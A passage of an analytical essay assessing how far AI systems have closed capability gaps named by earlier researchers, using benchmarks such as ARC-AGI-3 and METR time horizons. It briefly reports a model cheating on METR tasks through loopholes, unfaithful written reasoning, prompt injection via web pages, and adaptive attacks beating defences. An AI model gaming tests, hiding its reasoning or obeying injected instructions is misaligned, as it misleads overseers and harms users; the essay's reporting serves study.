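This works so well because a game's rules are the same each time. In medicine, two patients may react differently to the same drug for reasons nobody has recorded. In the example of the drug and blood pressure, a machine can't rerun a patient's illness and may not be allowed to experiment at all. ARC-AGI-3 also has few of the hidden common causes that Pearl's formulas were meant to handle. Success at these games therefore shows that machines can discover causes by acting, but not that they can discover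 them from messy records, so causal models get the middle rating.

The remedy here was partly one from the lists. Lake and colleagues had wanted machines to represent things as procedures, and Pearl had wanted explicit models that people could inspect. The systems that did best on ARC-AGI-3 wrote down explicit rules. But they had learned to do this in the same training as everything else, and their developers hadn't built in Pearl's diagrams or a theory of objects.

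### Learning from few examples

GPT-3 showed a kind of learning that hardly appeared on the lists. A user could put a few examples of a new task into the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers, and GPT-3 would often do the task without any change to its weights. Its developers tested it with invented words, much like Marcus's "schmister". Given a definition of "farduddle" as jumping up and down very fast, it could use the word in a sensible sentence.

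Models can learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt, but training their weights uses data as inefficiently as ever. A child of 13 has heard perhaps 100 million words at most. GPT-3 was trained on well over a thousand times as many, and later models on much more text.

Researchers made some progress on the original challenges without using language. For the Characters Challenge, Reuben Feinman and Brenden Lake built a program in 2020 that used neural networks but represented characters as strokes. Its error rate was just under 6%, lower than that of the purely neural programs but higher than that of people or the older program, which had more built in.

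Programs did beat the human score at Frostbite, but at first only with even more practice. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 became the first program to beat the standard human score on all 57 Atari games in a common collection. It took almost 80 billion frames, or more than 40 years of play. A year later, Weirui Ye and colleagues gave their program EfficientZero two hours on each of 26 games, as much time as the human professional had practised. Its median score was 109% of the human one. It learned a model of each game and used it to plan, as Lake and colleagues had recommended. But Frostbite was among its weak games, so the challenge in its strict form remained unmet for some time.

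ARC-AGI-3 repeats the challenge with games that are new to every model, and Astra needed fewer actions than most people to learn them. These games are simpler than Frostbite in one way, because they are turn-based.

Whether this counts as filling the gap depends on how a standard treats the text a model was trained on. Lake and colleagues allowed a machine to start with knowledge comparable to a person's, which training can supply. Chollet's measure is less favourable, because training on so much text lowers a model's score.

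A few researchers have tested how well a network can do without first training on large amounts of text. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, using only about a thousand puzzles. It solved 44% of a public set of Chollet's original puzzles. Vakde points out that every concept in the test puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles, which makes the task easier than it sounds. The same network solved only 7% of the harder second version. In the 2026 competition, a network trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the second version's public leaderboard.

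Learning from a few examples gets the top rating because people use it all the time. For example, they show a chatbot two invoices in the format they want, and it writes a third. Lake, Marcus and Chollet also wanted training to require less data, which hasn't yet been achieved for general-purpose models. Models also don't retain what they learn from a prompt, but that gap falls under continual learning.

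Lake and colleagues named learning-to-learn as part of the solution, and GPT-3's developers described its ability to learn from prompts in much the same terms. A network trained to predict text sees many short passages in which something new appears and then recurs, so it gets practice at learning quickly. The researchers who listed learning-to-learn were right about the principle, but they expected it to require something more specific than a very large amount of text.

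### Compositionality and transfer

Lake and Baroni's networks had failed on new combinations such as "jump twice" and on commands longer than any in training. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google solved their test with a language model by changing the prompt. They used 14 examples to show the model how to break a long command into short ones and translate those in order. The model got at least 99% right on every version, including the one with longer commands. When the examples showed only ordinary step-by-step reasoning, it got 16%.

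Lake and Baroni returned to the problem in 2023. They trained an ordinary network on a long series of small invented languages, so that it had to work out new words from a few examples each time. It made errors on fewer than 1% of commands like "jump twice", but still failed completely on longer commands. The network's structure had therefore been less of an obstacle than the kind of training it received. Fodor and Pylyshyn, whom both Marcus and Lake had cited, would probably have expected the structure to be the greater obstacle.

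Writing code is an everyday use of the same ability, since every new program combines known commands according to exact rules. People now use models to write code at work, so compositionality gets the top rating. The main argument against this rating is that Zhou's 2022 model needed people to show it how to divide up the problem, but newer models usually do this without being shown.

Chollet's puzzles test transfer as well, because each one has its own rule. At the end of 2023, Mitchell wrote that "no AI system today comes close" to people on these puzzles, but that was no longer true a year later.

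| Version | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, from 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 75.7% (OpenAI's o3, December 2024); 90.5% (GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025) |
| ARC-AGI-2, from 2025 | 24.03% (best competition entry, 2025) | 91.25% (best competition entry, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, from 2026 | 0.51% (March 2026) | 81.2% in the standard set-up; 100% with better memory (December 2026) |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the latest of these scores and also gives results for single models in both set-ups. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard set-up and 100% in the other. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% in the standard set-up and 97.5% in the other.

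In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. In the other, the developer's software preserves the model's earlier reasoning from move to move and condenses the history when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown in July how much these two settings matter. In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with both turned on, whereas no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

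Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credited this software for the score. That seems too harsh on the model. The software contains no information about any of the games, and human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. It would be unfair to test people while wiping their memory after each move. Still, the standard set-up allows notes, and a person relying on a notebook would lose much less than 30 points, so the models are evidently poor at judging what they will need to know later.

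The harder question is whether skills carry over to work unlike anything in training. Developers have greatly improved their models through reinforcement learning on coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. If skills transferred as well as the ARC scores suggest, those gains should also appear in work that is harder to check.

Transfer gets the middle rating because abilities carry over only in part, and slowly. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, asked models to design new tests of AI that its own researchers might use. Newsroom America reports that the researchers found none of the tests useful. Still, Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR called "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

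Chollet had expected progress to come from programs that search for short programs. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, tested this idea without a neural network. Their system searches for the simplest program that fits a puzzle's examples, and it solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the neural network that had won the previous year's competition, it scored 31.53%. Chollet's remedy thus works to some extent, but without neural networks it has come nowhere near the leading scores. Systems like Zeng's get the best of both by having a language model write the programs and a computer check them.

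### Planning with a model

A year after Sutton and Barto wrote that systems that plan with a learned model were rare, DeepMind described one called MuZero. Without being given the rules of chess or Go, it learned to predict what mattered for choosing a move, such as who was likely to win, and used those predictions to search ahead. It matched AlphaZero, which had been given the rules, and also did extremely well on Atari games.

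Games are short, however, compared with most of the work people do. The usual measure of how well AI agents handle longer work is METR's time horizon. For each task in its collection, METR estimates how long a human expert takes. It then fits a curve to an agent's successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ).

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time, and *b* determines how quickly the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is eight hours and *b* is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a two-hour task and a 20% chance on a 32-hour one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon describes the difficulty of the task. An agent usually finishes much faster than a person would.

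Horizons grew quickly in 2026. At the start of the year, the best measured model was Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours. Cotra had predicted 24 hours for the end of December, but by March Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours and Cotra thought the prediction was much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). METR published its latest results in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a rate equivalent to tenfold growth in a year.

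The upward trend in these numbers is clear, but the exact lengths are uncertain. Most of the human times for the long tasks are estimates, because few people will spend a week on a test task. Opus 4.6's 12 hours came with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

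*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, found a different problem. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any more difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This means the early gains were less impressive than they look, and the recent ones are less of a routine continuation of the trend.

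Models can also cheat by exploiting loopholes, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on some tasks when METR tested it in June. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives three time horizons for the model: about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if attempts with cheating are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR didn't consider any of them reliable. An agent that finds a loophole may be planning very well, but for a goal different from its user's.

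Horizons are much shorter on real assignments. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents completed research tasks without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

By this measure, the task length at which agents succeed half the time is probably no more than about three hours, compared with a working week on METR's tasks. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of the tasks on monitoring training runs, but 25% of those on writing the code that runs a finished model for users.

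The investor Ramez Naam required a higher success rate, 80%, and found even shorter horizons in the companies' internal data. Faisal reports Naam's figures as nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart were roughly five and eleven hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

Part of this difference arises because the two sets of hours measure different things. METR's tasks are self-contained, and its human times come from people who were new to them, like freelancers on their first day. OpenAI's estimates are for work inside a company, where an experienced employee can do in two hours what might take a newcomer a day. The agent is more like the newcomer, but the comparison is also meant to show whether it can overcome that, because a good planner would find out what it needed to know. McCarthy would have called a METR task a bounded problem, because somebody has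 already decided what matters.

Human researchers also still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), although agents can carry out well-defined research tasks of a few days. Planning with a model gets the middle rating for these reasons. An optimist can fairly reply that the real-world figures are rising fast too, since success on OpenAI's own tasks of four to eight hours nearly tripled in seven months.

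MuZero showed that the remedy Sutton and Barto had proposed works, at least for games. The agents that do office work instead learned most of what they know about the world from text, and then practised on long tasks with checkable answers. When such an agent writes out a plan, it isn't always clear whether it has predicted the results of each step or is following the pattern of plans it has read. Its success on long tasks doesn't settle the question, since a system may be able to complete a long task by reacting sensibly to each new result, without looking far ahead. ARC-AGI-3 provides better evidence that AI models can plan in the sense used in the lists, because the best systems on it test their moves on a model of the environment before they make them.

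## What became of the gaps that few named?

Developers closed some of the gaps that few named. They worked around others by building useful systems that lack the missing ability. A workaround shows that the gap didn't block progress, but not that human-level AI can do without the ability, because people often supply what the machine lacks. The table rates the seven abilities that only one school named exactly.

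| Little-shared gap | Rating in late 2026 | Closed or worked around? |
|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | Still open | Worked around with long prompts, notes and retraining |
| Metareasoning | Met on tests but unreliable outside them | Partly closed by training models to reason at length |
| Elaboration tolerance | Met in ordinary use | Closed, because models work in English |
| Reasoning about contexts | Met on tests but unreliable outside them | Partly closed in the same way |
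| Choosing one's own tasks | Met on tests but unreliable outside them | Worked around, because people supply the tasks |
| Inventing larger actions to plan with | Met on tests but unreliable outside them | Worked around, because text describes many such actions |
| Skilled handling of objects | Met on tests but unreliable outside them | Neither, and it still holds robots back |

### Continual learning

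The weights of a deployed language model normally stay the same while people use it, so a model that spends a day learning how an office files its invoices has the same weights the next morning. Developers compensate by putting the model's earlier experience in long prompts, having the model write notes for later use, and periodically training a new version.

They can't simply keep training the old version on each day's work. According to Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, new data usually has either too much effect on a network or too little. The most common way to add a lot of new data was to discard the network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together. For a large language model, that can cost millions of dollars.

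Prompts and notes require fewer resources, but a model might use them only to look things up. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that many tests supply a history and then ask questions about it, which shows that a system can find old information but not that it has learned to do anything new. Better evidence of learning would be that feedback on one task improves the system's work on later ones.

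*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) uses six series of tasks to look for this kind of improvement. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, with up to 15 exploratory searches for each. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. An agent that works this out early needs fewer searches later. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so the agent has to discard some of what it has learned.

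They ran each system once with its earlier experience and once starting afresh on every question, then calculated

(score with experience − score without it) ÷ (highest possible score − score without it).

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of the 60 points still available, or 25%. The best system in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the prompt, gained 25.4% on average. The same model gained 18.2% with only a notepad. Many systems kept using mistaken early conclusions even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

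Agents still do much better with notes than without them. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten models over 346 rounds of work, and every form of memory improved every model's results. Elaborate memory software was less clearly worthwhile, since it did worse than the agents' own built-in notes in 11 of 50 comparisons. *AhaBench* (2026) found that experience with hints helped some models, but all of them lost much of their gain once the hints stopped.

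The clearest change during 2026 came in Earthborne Rangers, a board game that the research group Epoch AI chose because it is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorized it. The player explores a wilderness and can achieve up to 21 objectives. In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that three leading models showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs, although they could take notes and had been told that only the last six would count. All three achieved far fewer objectives than an experienced human player, who had achieved 20.

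By October some models were improving with practice. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* compares a model's best score after eight practice games with its best score without practice. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with practice in one version of the test, and other leading models achieved two or three more. An outside audit had found that the agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. Epoch declined to make the agents tidy their notes because it considered keeping good notes part of what it was measuring.

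A player can get a high score in this game without learning. According to Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra scored perfectly on over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the best human player had also used. Epoch then banned the card because it let players skip most of the strategy the test was meant to measure.

### Can a network keep learning?

A network that learns continually can overwrite what it knows, and it can also become worse at learning. Sutton was one of the researchers who demonstrated this second problem, which Dohare and colleagues call loss of plasticity.

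The researchers gave a network a long series of small tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. The tasks didn't get harder, and each test covered only the task the network had just learned, so forgetting couldn't explain a fall in its scores. On early tasks, the network classified up to 88% of new pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as a network with no hidden layers, which can learn only very simple distinctions.

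A simulated ant trained to walk with a standard reinforcement learning method had a similar problem. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, even though its surroundings had not changed. After 20 million steps it could no longer learn to walk forward efficiently, and most of the units in its network had stopped responding to any input.

The researchers' remedy, continual backpropagation, is fairly simple. At each step, it gives new random weights to a tiny proportion of the units that contribute least, so the network always has some fresh units to learn with. A penalty on large weights also prevented most of the loss of learning ability in the picture tasks. The researchers used small networks because running the experiments on large language models would have cost too much. The results therefore establish that standard training can reduce a network's ability to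 learn, but not how soon this would happen to a model like Astra.

In 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. They described their plans in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Sutton called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He proposes combining continual backpropagation with a separate learning rate that the system learns for each weight.

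Separate learning speeds could help the cleaning robot that predicts how long a room will take. Suppose it has learned that the large, uncarpeted kitchen takes 10 minutes, so its weight for large rooms is 10 and its weight for carpets is still 0. It then cleans the large, carpeted lounge, which takes 30 minutes. If it divides the correction of 20 equally, both weights rise by 10, and it now predicts 20 minutes for the kitchen. If it has learned to change the weight for large rooms very slowly, nearly all the correction goes to the carpet weight, and both predictions are about right. It is hard to learn which weights should change slowly in a network with billions of them.

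Javed doesn't think developers can add this to an existing model, because the model has to learn the speeds along with everything else. Oak Lab would have to train a new one from scratch. The founders' long-term target is a model with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Javed conceded that this is impossible with current hardware. The company has not yet published any results.

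Other researchers are trying to change the weights of ordinary language models after release. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, from October 2026, proposes a sleep phase in which a model absorbs new facts, much like the memory replay that Hassabis and colleagues had described in the brain. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, discusses a paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues in which a model with 27 billion weights adjusts some of them itself. Fan's team tested this by damaging the model and having it repair the fault. Repairing a known fault is easier to check than learning a new job, and perhaps easier to do.

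Products already offer a limited version of continual learning. The company behind Cursor, a program for writing code, updates its autocomplete model with data pooled from many users. Javed accepts this as continual learning but considers it inefficient, because one user can't teach a personal copy anything specific.

Sutton and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagreed about whether a model needs to change its weights to learn. Sutton said that language models can't be surprised in any meaningful sense, because they don't change when something unexpected happens. Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, replied that a model can notice halfway through a maths problem that its approach is wrong and start again with another. Patel is right that this is a form of learning, and the October results show that it can last for several long games, but only while the text stays in the prompt or the notes. Continual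 learning gets the lowest rating because no general-purpose model in ordinary use keeps building on its own experience the way an employee does. Still, learning from prompts and notes has been good enough for models with frozen weights to take over a large amount of coding and office work.

### Metareasoning and introspection

Early language models did the same amount of calculation for every word, so they could hardly vary how long they worked on a question. That changed in 2024 with OpenAI's o1, the first widely used model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

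The Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025 how such behaviour can arise. It trained a model called R1-Zero on problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for getting them right in the required format. During training, its reasoning grew from hundreds of words to thousands. The model began to check its work and abandon unpromising approaches, though nobody had shown it how. Its score on a difficult maths competition rose from 16% to 71%.

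This partly achieves what Russell wanted, since the model divides its effort among different kinds of thinking, such as trying an example, checking a step or looking for another method. But Russell also wanted machines to judge when to stop thinking, and R1-Zero's reward included no penalty for taking longer.

One predictable result was that models overthought easy questions. In late 2024 Xingyu Chen and colleagues asked several models for the sum of 2 and 3. Reasoning models used about 20 times as many words as ordinary ones, and one of them worked out the answer 13 times in a single response. Developers have since trained models to adjust their effort to the task. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that GPT-5-Codex wrote 94% less than GPT-5 on the requests that needed the least work and spent about twice as long as GPT-5 on those that needed the most.

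Models also sometimes seem to stop too early. In 2025, Apple researchers gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. The models thought longer as the puzzles grew, but beyond a certain size they thought less, even though they had room for more. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, where moving a stack of *n* discs from one peg to another takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Fifteen discs take 32,767 moves, so it may be sensible for a model not to write them all out. Critics also pointed out that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles in the study were impossible. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that models stop when they shouldn't.

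Introspection has improved less. Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out the last digit. When they asked the model how it got 95, its answer described carrying the one, the standard school method. It had evidently learned from text how to explain addition, separately from learning to add.

Written reasoning can mislead in the same way. In another Anthropic study from 2025, researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

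Models do have some access to their own states. Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time, but it hardly ever reported one when nothing had been added, so its correct answers weren't lucky guesses.

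Metareasoning gets the middle rating. Models allocate effort well enough for everyday use, but developers still offer settings for how much a model should reason, which leaves part of the decision to the user. A model's written account of its own reasoning is useful evidence but not a reliable record.

### Elaboration tolerance and contexts

Language models closed this gap by using English, whose tolerance McCarthy had set as the standard for his logic. A user can add that there is one oar on each bank without a programmer having to redesign anything.

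Some of McCarthy's variants added details that should make no difference, such as that the boat is a rowboat. Solvers also have to assume that the puzzle would have mentioned a bridge or a visa requirement if there were one. Language models handled some of this badly at first. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested them by adding irrelevant remarks to school maths problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but several models subtracted the five small ones. On such problems, the accuracy of o1-preview fell by 17.5 percentage points, and that of one small model by about 65.

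Models made a different mistake when the changes did matter. In 2025, Kaixuan Huang and colleagues altered 279 hard competition problems so that the usual method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 points lower on these than on the originals, partly because models overlooked the change and applied the familiar method.

A 2025 study by Philippe Laban and colleagues came closer to ordinary use by spreading the facts of a task over several messages, as people often do in conversation. The 15 models tested scored on average 39% lower than when they received everything at once. They tended to guess the missing facts, answer too soon and then stick to their guesses. The researchers advised users who run into this problem to start a new conversation and put all the facts in one message.

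That advice amounts to starting over, which elaboration tolerance should make unnecessary. Another reader could reasonably choose the middle rating for this reason, especially since Asawa and colleagues saw a similar tendency to keep early beliefs in 2026. The top rating seems fairer because starting a new conversation takes a user a minute, whereas McCarthy complained that a programmer had to rebuild the representation. People also often ask for the same recipe without eggs or the same contract under Scottish law, and models usually make the other changes needed.

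Both examples also involve contexts. A model can say what is true in Scottish law, in a novel or in a physics exam, and move between them. It is less reliable at keeping contexts apart when someone is trying to confuse it. Suppose an agent is summarizing a web page that contains an instruction to send the user's emails to a stranger. In McCarthy's notation, the instruction belongs to the context of the page, not the context of the user's request. Agents sometimes follow such instructions, a problem known as prompt injection. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that it will probably never be fully solved. Because of this weakness, reasoning about contexts gets the middle rating.

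Lake and colleagues considered intuitive psychology part of the foundation of thought. Here, too, language models did better on standard tests than on altered ones. In the usual test, someone sees a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and the model has to say what that person thinks is inside. In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that language models could pass such tests. Tomer Ullman, one of Lake's co-authors, then made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 still answered "chocolate". Later models handle this change, and chatbots usually give sensible advice about what a friend or colleague may be thinking. Intuitive psychology falls under common sense, which has the middle rating.

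### Choosing tasks and inventing actions

Sutton and Barto wanted a machine that sets some of its own tasks, and Russell wanted one that invents the larger actions it needs for planning. Voyager, a 2023 system by Guanzhi Wang and colleagues, did some of both in the video game Minecraft. It prompted GPT-4 to suggest a next task suited to its situation, such as making a better pickaxe, and then to write a short program for that task. If the program worked, Voyager stored it under a description and could use it as a single step in later programs. Voyager found 3.3 times as many different items as earlier systems, without any change to GPT-4's weights.

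Absolute Zero, from 2025, did change the weights. Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a model invent programming puzzles and then try to solve them. If it solved a puzzle in a fraction *p* of its attempts, the reward for having invented the puzzle was

1 − *p*,

or nothing if *p* was 0 or 1. A puzzle that it solved once in eight attempts earned 7/8, and an impossible one earned nothing. This encourages it to look for puzzles at the edge of its ability, which resembles the reward for learning progress that Sutton and Barto had discussed. The model became better at maths and coding than similar models trained on thousands of problems written by people.

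In both systems, the researchers decided what counted as interesting. Wang's team told GPT-4 to discover as many different things as possible, and Zhao's team chose programming because a computer could check the answers.

Without such help, models explore little. In Earthborne Rangers, players choose a deck of cards before each game, and the best deck can probably score twice as much as the worst. Epoch counted 32 broad types of deck. The models could use most of their games to experiment, yet each used its most common type in 50% to 100% of them. Newer models didn't explore more, and Claude Opus 4.8 tried only a fraction as many decks as Opus 4.1.

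This gap has hardly slowed AI down, because companies and users have plenty of tasks to give it. An agent working on a large program sets itself many smaller tasks, but they serve a goal that somebody gave it. The missing ability would matter more for a machine that had to decide what was worth doing.

Russell's gap has a similar workaround, because language models learn larger actions from text, much as people learn them from their culture. Text describes travellers booking a flight and then packing, so a model can plan a trip without discovering either action. Coding agents also write small programs and reuse them.

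Sutton and colleagues had proposed in 2022 that an agent should set itself a subtask, learn a way to achieve it, learn to predict the results, and then plan with that new action. This is part of the work leading up to Oak, the eleventh of their twelve steps and presumably the source of the company's name. In the Sequoia interview, Sutton said that no system in the field had learned a model and then planned with it. MuZero is a clear exception. Javed's narrower claim, that no system does this with abstractions it has discovered for itself, is easier to defend. His example was elite athletes, who often invent terms for very specific movements because nobody else has needed to distinguish them.

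### Hands and eyes

Robots had no equivalent of the internet to learn from, because text contains very little information about how hard to grip a wet glass. The main remedy has been to record people operating robots and to train one network on many tasks. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested such a network, π0.5, in homes that weren't in its training data. It could put dishes in a sink and make a bed, though it often made mistakes. In November a later version made espresso drinks for 13 hours, after it had practised and people had corrected its errors.

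The warehouse work that Brooks described has advanced too. In May 2025, Amazon announced Vulcan, a robot with a sense of touch. It can pick and store about 75% of the kinds of items in the company's warehouses, and it signals a person to help with the rest. A warehouse is still easier for a robot than a home, because Amazon decides how the shelves are built and what goes on them.

Better control may not be enough to make robots dexterous. Brooks had concluded from the cheap plastic grabber that human dexterity comes mostly from control. But when *The Wall Street Journal* tried out the home robot Neo in October 2025, the robot took about five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher, even with a person controlling it remotely. The operator couldn't feel what the robot touched. By then, Brooks himself put more weight on touch, pointing out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors.

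Perception has come further than manipulation, partly because engineers didn't reproduce everything human vision does. Driverless taxis have carried paying passengers through ordinary city traffic since 2020. The taxis have lasers and radar as well as cameras, so they can measure the distance to a red object without working out that it is red. They still make mistakes that few careful drivers would. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars drove past stopped school buses.

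Skilled handling gets the middle rating, and it is the clearest case of a gap that few named but that still blocks progress. A company can't easily work around a robot that drops things, whereas it can retrain a model that doesn't learn.

### Transparency and altered inputs

Marcus also complained that networks are opaque and easy to fool. The fourteen abilities don't cover either problem, but on the same scale transparency would get the middle rating and resistance to altered inputs would get the lowest.

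A network's weights are easy to print out but hard to interpret, because each unit helps represent many unrelated concepts. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a second network to describe the activity inside Claude 3 Sonnet as a combination of a few "features" from a list of up to 34 million. One feature became active when the model read about the Golden Gate Bridge or saw a picture of it. When the researchers kept that feature highly active, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Because this was an intervention in Pearl's sense, it showed that the feature affects what the model writes and isn't merely correlated with it.

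A year later, the researchers could follow some answers through several steps. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku first activated features for Texas and then answered Austin. When they replaced those features with the ones for California, it answered Sacramento. But the method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours of work. They could explain parts of particular answers but were far from being able to rule out that a model would ever do something dangerous. Meanwhile, doctors and programmers have adopted models whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

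Even very strong systems remain easy to fool. Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, which plays Go better than any person. Their program played so badly that amateurs could beat it, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo failed to detect was in danger. One of the researchers, without a computer's help, used the same trick to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program. In 2024 the team found that newly trained opponents could also beat versions of KataGo with added defences.

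Language models have the same weakness. In October 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues examined 12 published defences against prompts designed to make a model misbehave. Most of the defences had looked nearly perfect in their developers' own tests, but attacks adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time. People still use language models, but this weakness limits what they can safely delegate to them. An agent that reads strangers' web pages and can spend its user's money is a risk, so developers usually have it ask for approval before it pays.

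## Did the agreed gaps prove harder than the others?

As far as fourteen ratings can show, the agreed gaps did not prove harder than the others. Three of the seven agreed gaps have the top rating, "met in ordinary use", compared with one of the seven gaps that few lists shared. Continual learning, the only gap still open, is in the second group.

| | Met in ordinary use | Met on tests but unreliable outside them | Still open |
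|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed gaps (7) | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Little-shared gaps (7) | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Disputed gaps (4) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Undisputed gaps (10) | 3 | 6 | 1 |

The four gaps with the top rating are language, learning from few examples, compositionality and elaboration tolerance.

In the last two rows, a gap counts as disputed if it matches one of the questions that divided Cremer's optimists and pessimists. The four disputed gaps are causal models, compositionality, transfer and planning. One of these four has the top rating, as do three of the other ten, so the shares are almost equal.

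A looser definition of "disputed" reverses the order. Researchers also argued over whether ordinary training could supply common sense, grammar and learning from few examples. Hassabis and colleagues were more hopeful about continual learning than Sutton and Barto, and the dispute about planning touched on inventing larger actions. If these five gaps also count as disputed, three of the nine disputed gaps have the top rating, compared with one of the five undisputed ones. We can therefore infer very little about what became of a gap from whether researchers argued about it.

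### How much can fourteen gaps show?

If agreement made no difference, the four top ratings would fall on the fourteen gaps at random. There are 1,001 ways to choose four gaps from fourteen. In 35 × 7 = 245 of them, three of the four are agreed gaps, and in another 35 all four are. At least three of the four would therefore be agreed gaps in 280 cases out of 1,001, or 28% of the time, by chance alone. Researchers usually want that figure below 5% before they take a difference seriously.

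The ratings are also judgements, and a few could easily have been different. If learning from few examples dropped to the middle rating, the agreed gaps would lead by only two to one, and the figure would be 50%. If instead common sense rose and elaboration tolerance dropped, they would lead by four to nothing and the figure would be 3.5%, so changing two debatable ratings would make a weak result look strong.

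The calculation also treats the fourteen outcomes as independent, but all four top ratings were due to the same family of language models. Even if the outcomes were independent, a study would need roughly 40 gaps in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of this size, and Cremer's experts listed only 40 limitations in total.

Changing the counting rule moves several gaps between the agreed and little-shared groups. Causal models and compositionality drop out of the agreed group if three schools must name a gap on the strict reading. If three schools on the generous reading are enough, every little-shared gap joins the agreed group except reasoning about contexts and skilled handling of objects.

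| Rule for an agreed gap | Agreed gaps with top rating | Other gaps with top rating | Chance of a result at least this favourable to agreed gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three schools, at least two of them strict | 3 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 28% |
| Three schools, all strict | 2 of 5 | 2 of 9 | 45% |
| Three schools on the generous reading | 4 of 12 | 0 of 2 | 49% |

The agreed gaps do better than the others in all three rows, but the rows use the same fourteen ratings, so they aren't independent evidence. Under the generous rule, the one gap still open is an agreed gap. The ratings are weak evidence against the idea that the agreed gaps were much harder, because most of the top ratings should then have gone to the other group. They don't show whether the agreed gaps were somewhat easier or no different.

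### Why did some gaps close before others?

If agreement doesn't explain the order, at least five other explanations might, but each fails to fit at least one gap.

| Explanation | A gap that fits | A gap that doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
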